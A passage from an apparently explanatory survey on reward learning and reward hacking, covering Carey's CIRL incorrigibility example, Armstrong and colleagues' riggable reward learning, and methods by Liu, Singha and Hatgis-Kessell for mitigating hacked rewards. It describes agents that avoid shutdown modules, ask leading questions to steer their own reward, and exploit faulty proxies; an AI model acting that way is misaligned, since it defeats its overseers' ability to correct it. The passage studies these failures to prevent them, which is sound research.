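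Defenders of the approach can reply that a robot that has learned the right reward no longer needs correction, but this reply works only if the robot's confidence that it has learned the right reward is justified. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that a robot acting on an imperfect human's underlying preferences can do better than one that obeys literal instructions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this behavior is desirable, citing Milli and colleagues for the view that it is and Carey for the view that it is a flaw.

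Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the robot's model of the possible rewards is wrong. In his example, one action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and another is always worth 1. The human knows which case applies and advises the robot. With probability 10%, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot believes that the −50 is 54. It then considers the first action better in either case, so no advice can change its choice. The robot therefore takes the action when it is worth −50 in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average reward. Since no game can be worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

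A shutdown instruction that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no benefit in obeying it. More evidence doesn't help either, because the true reward isn't among those the robot considers. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

If the programmers make shutdown automatic, the human can achieve an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and shutting down any robot that does something else. But a robot that can avoid the situation in which shutdown works will do so. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down fixes this only if avoiding shutdown would slightly reduce its reward. If avoidance would increase its reward even slightly, the robot will still avoid shutdown. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system contains errors. The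 robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and his examples don't solve that problem.

### Agents that steer what they learn

The controller that asks about $w$ treats the owner's answer as evidence of a fact that its question can't change. A designer might instead program it to adopt whatever number the owner gives. If the controller can then get the owner to say 3 by how it phrases the question, it expects a total of 9 instead of 5.5, which gives it a reason to ask a leading question.

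Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward while trying to maximize it. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers but can't alter. They call it riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward it learns on average. A Bayesian agent can't rig its beliefs, because the average of its possible later beliefs always equals its present belief.

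In their example, a child will adopt the career that a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother even if doing so reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. Asking the father would have been better under both reward functions.

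Even when an agent can't rig the process that determines its reward, it can still gain by changing that process. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. The probability that it ends up with a reward for a White win is 1/2 either way, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

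Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and the agent had to walk to a parent to ask. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it receives, with one that is always rewarded according to what the mother would say if asked. They treated the second agent's reward as the correct one.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Its correct reward | Second agent's reward |
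|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and heads for the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the last two cases, the standard agent scored 4.9 and 5.2 by its own measure, so that measure didn't reveal the problem. In the second case, the agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but its reward would change only if it asked, so until then it counted half of the banker's reward.

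The second agent illustrates a general remedy, which is to base the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent can still influence what they actually say, but has no reason to. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this requires settling a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They also expect that a learning process people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

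### Planning against many possible rewards

A designer may be unable to list the possible intended rewards or give each a probability. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only a reference policy and the correlation $\kappa$ between the specified and intended rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over all rewards with that correlation to the specified reward.

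Suppose that $\hat r$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and that every candidate for $r$ does too. Each candidate is then $\kappa$ times $\hat r$ plus a part that is uncorrelated with $\hat r$. The worst candidate penalizes the changes from the reference policy as heavily as that second part allows, which gives the policy $\pi$ a value of

$$\kappa\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2}.$$

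Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the occupancies of $\pi$ differ from those of the reference policy. The subtracted term removes the part of that difference that $\hat r$ explains, so the penalty applies only to the rest.

The earlier one-day choice between running fast, running carefully and idling shows the effect. The meter gives 2, 1 and −3, and the true values are 1, 2 and −3. If the reference policy picks each action a third of the time, the correlation is $13/14$, or about 0.93. The policy with the best worst-case value is the same mix of fast and careful running at which early stopping ended. For this mix the penalty is zero, so every candidate on the same scale as the meter's reward gives it the same value, 1.44. Always running fast would guarantee only 1.

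Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering grid and language model training, with five random seeds each. They compared it mainly with an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues that also penalizes departures from a reference policy. The new method had better worst-case returns and was competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are less surprising because the method optimizes for them.

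The method depends on $\kappa$, which the designer usually doesn't know. Liu and colleagues trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they say there is no principled way to choose it. The correlation also doesn't constrain the intended reward for actions that the reference policy never takes, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad. In theory the agent should avoid those actions completely, but some trained policies still took them, and the evaluation of returns left out those episodes.

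Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This assumption narrows the set of candidate rewards and shows which weights would do the most harm. The version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing in training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead gives less weight to rewards on which several value estimates, or several human raters, disagree. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacks, but assumes that disagreement limits how wrong the reward can be. The meter that counts defective parts violates this assumption, because three such meters would agree on the same wrong reading of 3.

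### Repairing the reward from comparisons

When only a few entries of $\hat r$ are wrong, a designer may be able to correct those and keep the rest. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction and add it to the specified reward. In each round, they train an agent on the current reward, and a person compares its episodes with those of a reference policy. They then update the correction to fit the person's preferences.

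Suppose the specified reward for running a Worn machine is 3 and the intended one is 1. Starting from Worn, the agent runs the machine every day. The reference policy repairs it on Wednesday and runs it on Thursday and Friday. By Friday, its machine may be Good or Worn, so its episodes are worth 7 or 4 to the owner, and the agent's is worth 3. The owner prefers the reference policy's episode both times. If $x$ is the repaired reward for running a Worn machine, agreeing with the owner requires

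$$3x < 7 \quad\text{and}\quad 3x < 3 + x,$$

so $x$ must be below 1.5. As long as it isn't below −1, the optimal policy is then the one the owner wants. The comparisons have fixed the behaviour without revealing the exact reward.

Raising the reward for repairs would also satisfy the owner's preferences. The training method chooses between such corrections by discouraging changes to the rewards of episodes that the specified reward already ranked correctly. When the specified reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse episode over raising that of the better one. This suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common kind of reward hacking. Both tendencies weaken over time, so the method can still correct other errors.

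They tested it on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with three random seeds each. By the end of training, it matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. After two rounds of corrections, it was well ahead on every task except traffic, where it tied with one alternative. It did better than its reference policy on all four tasks, and still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. But on the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward made performance worse, so the repair hadn't removed every error.

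Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences that reflect how far each episode falls short of optimal behaviour. The experiments used noisy preferences, but a computer generated them from the true reward. But an owner who hadn't noticed the defective parts would prefer episodes in which the machine is never repaired. His preferences would match the specified reward, so the method would leave the reward unchanged.
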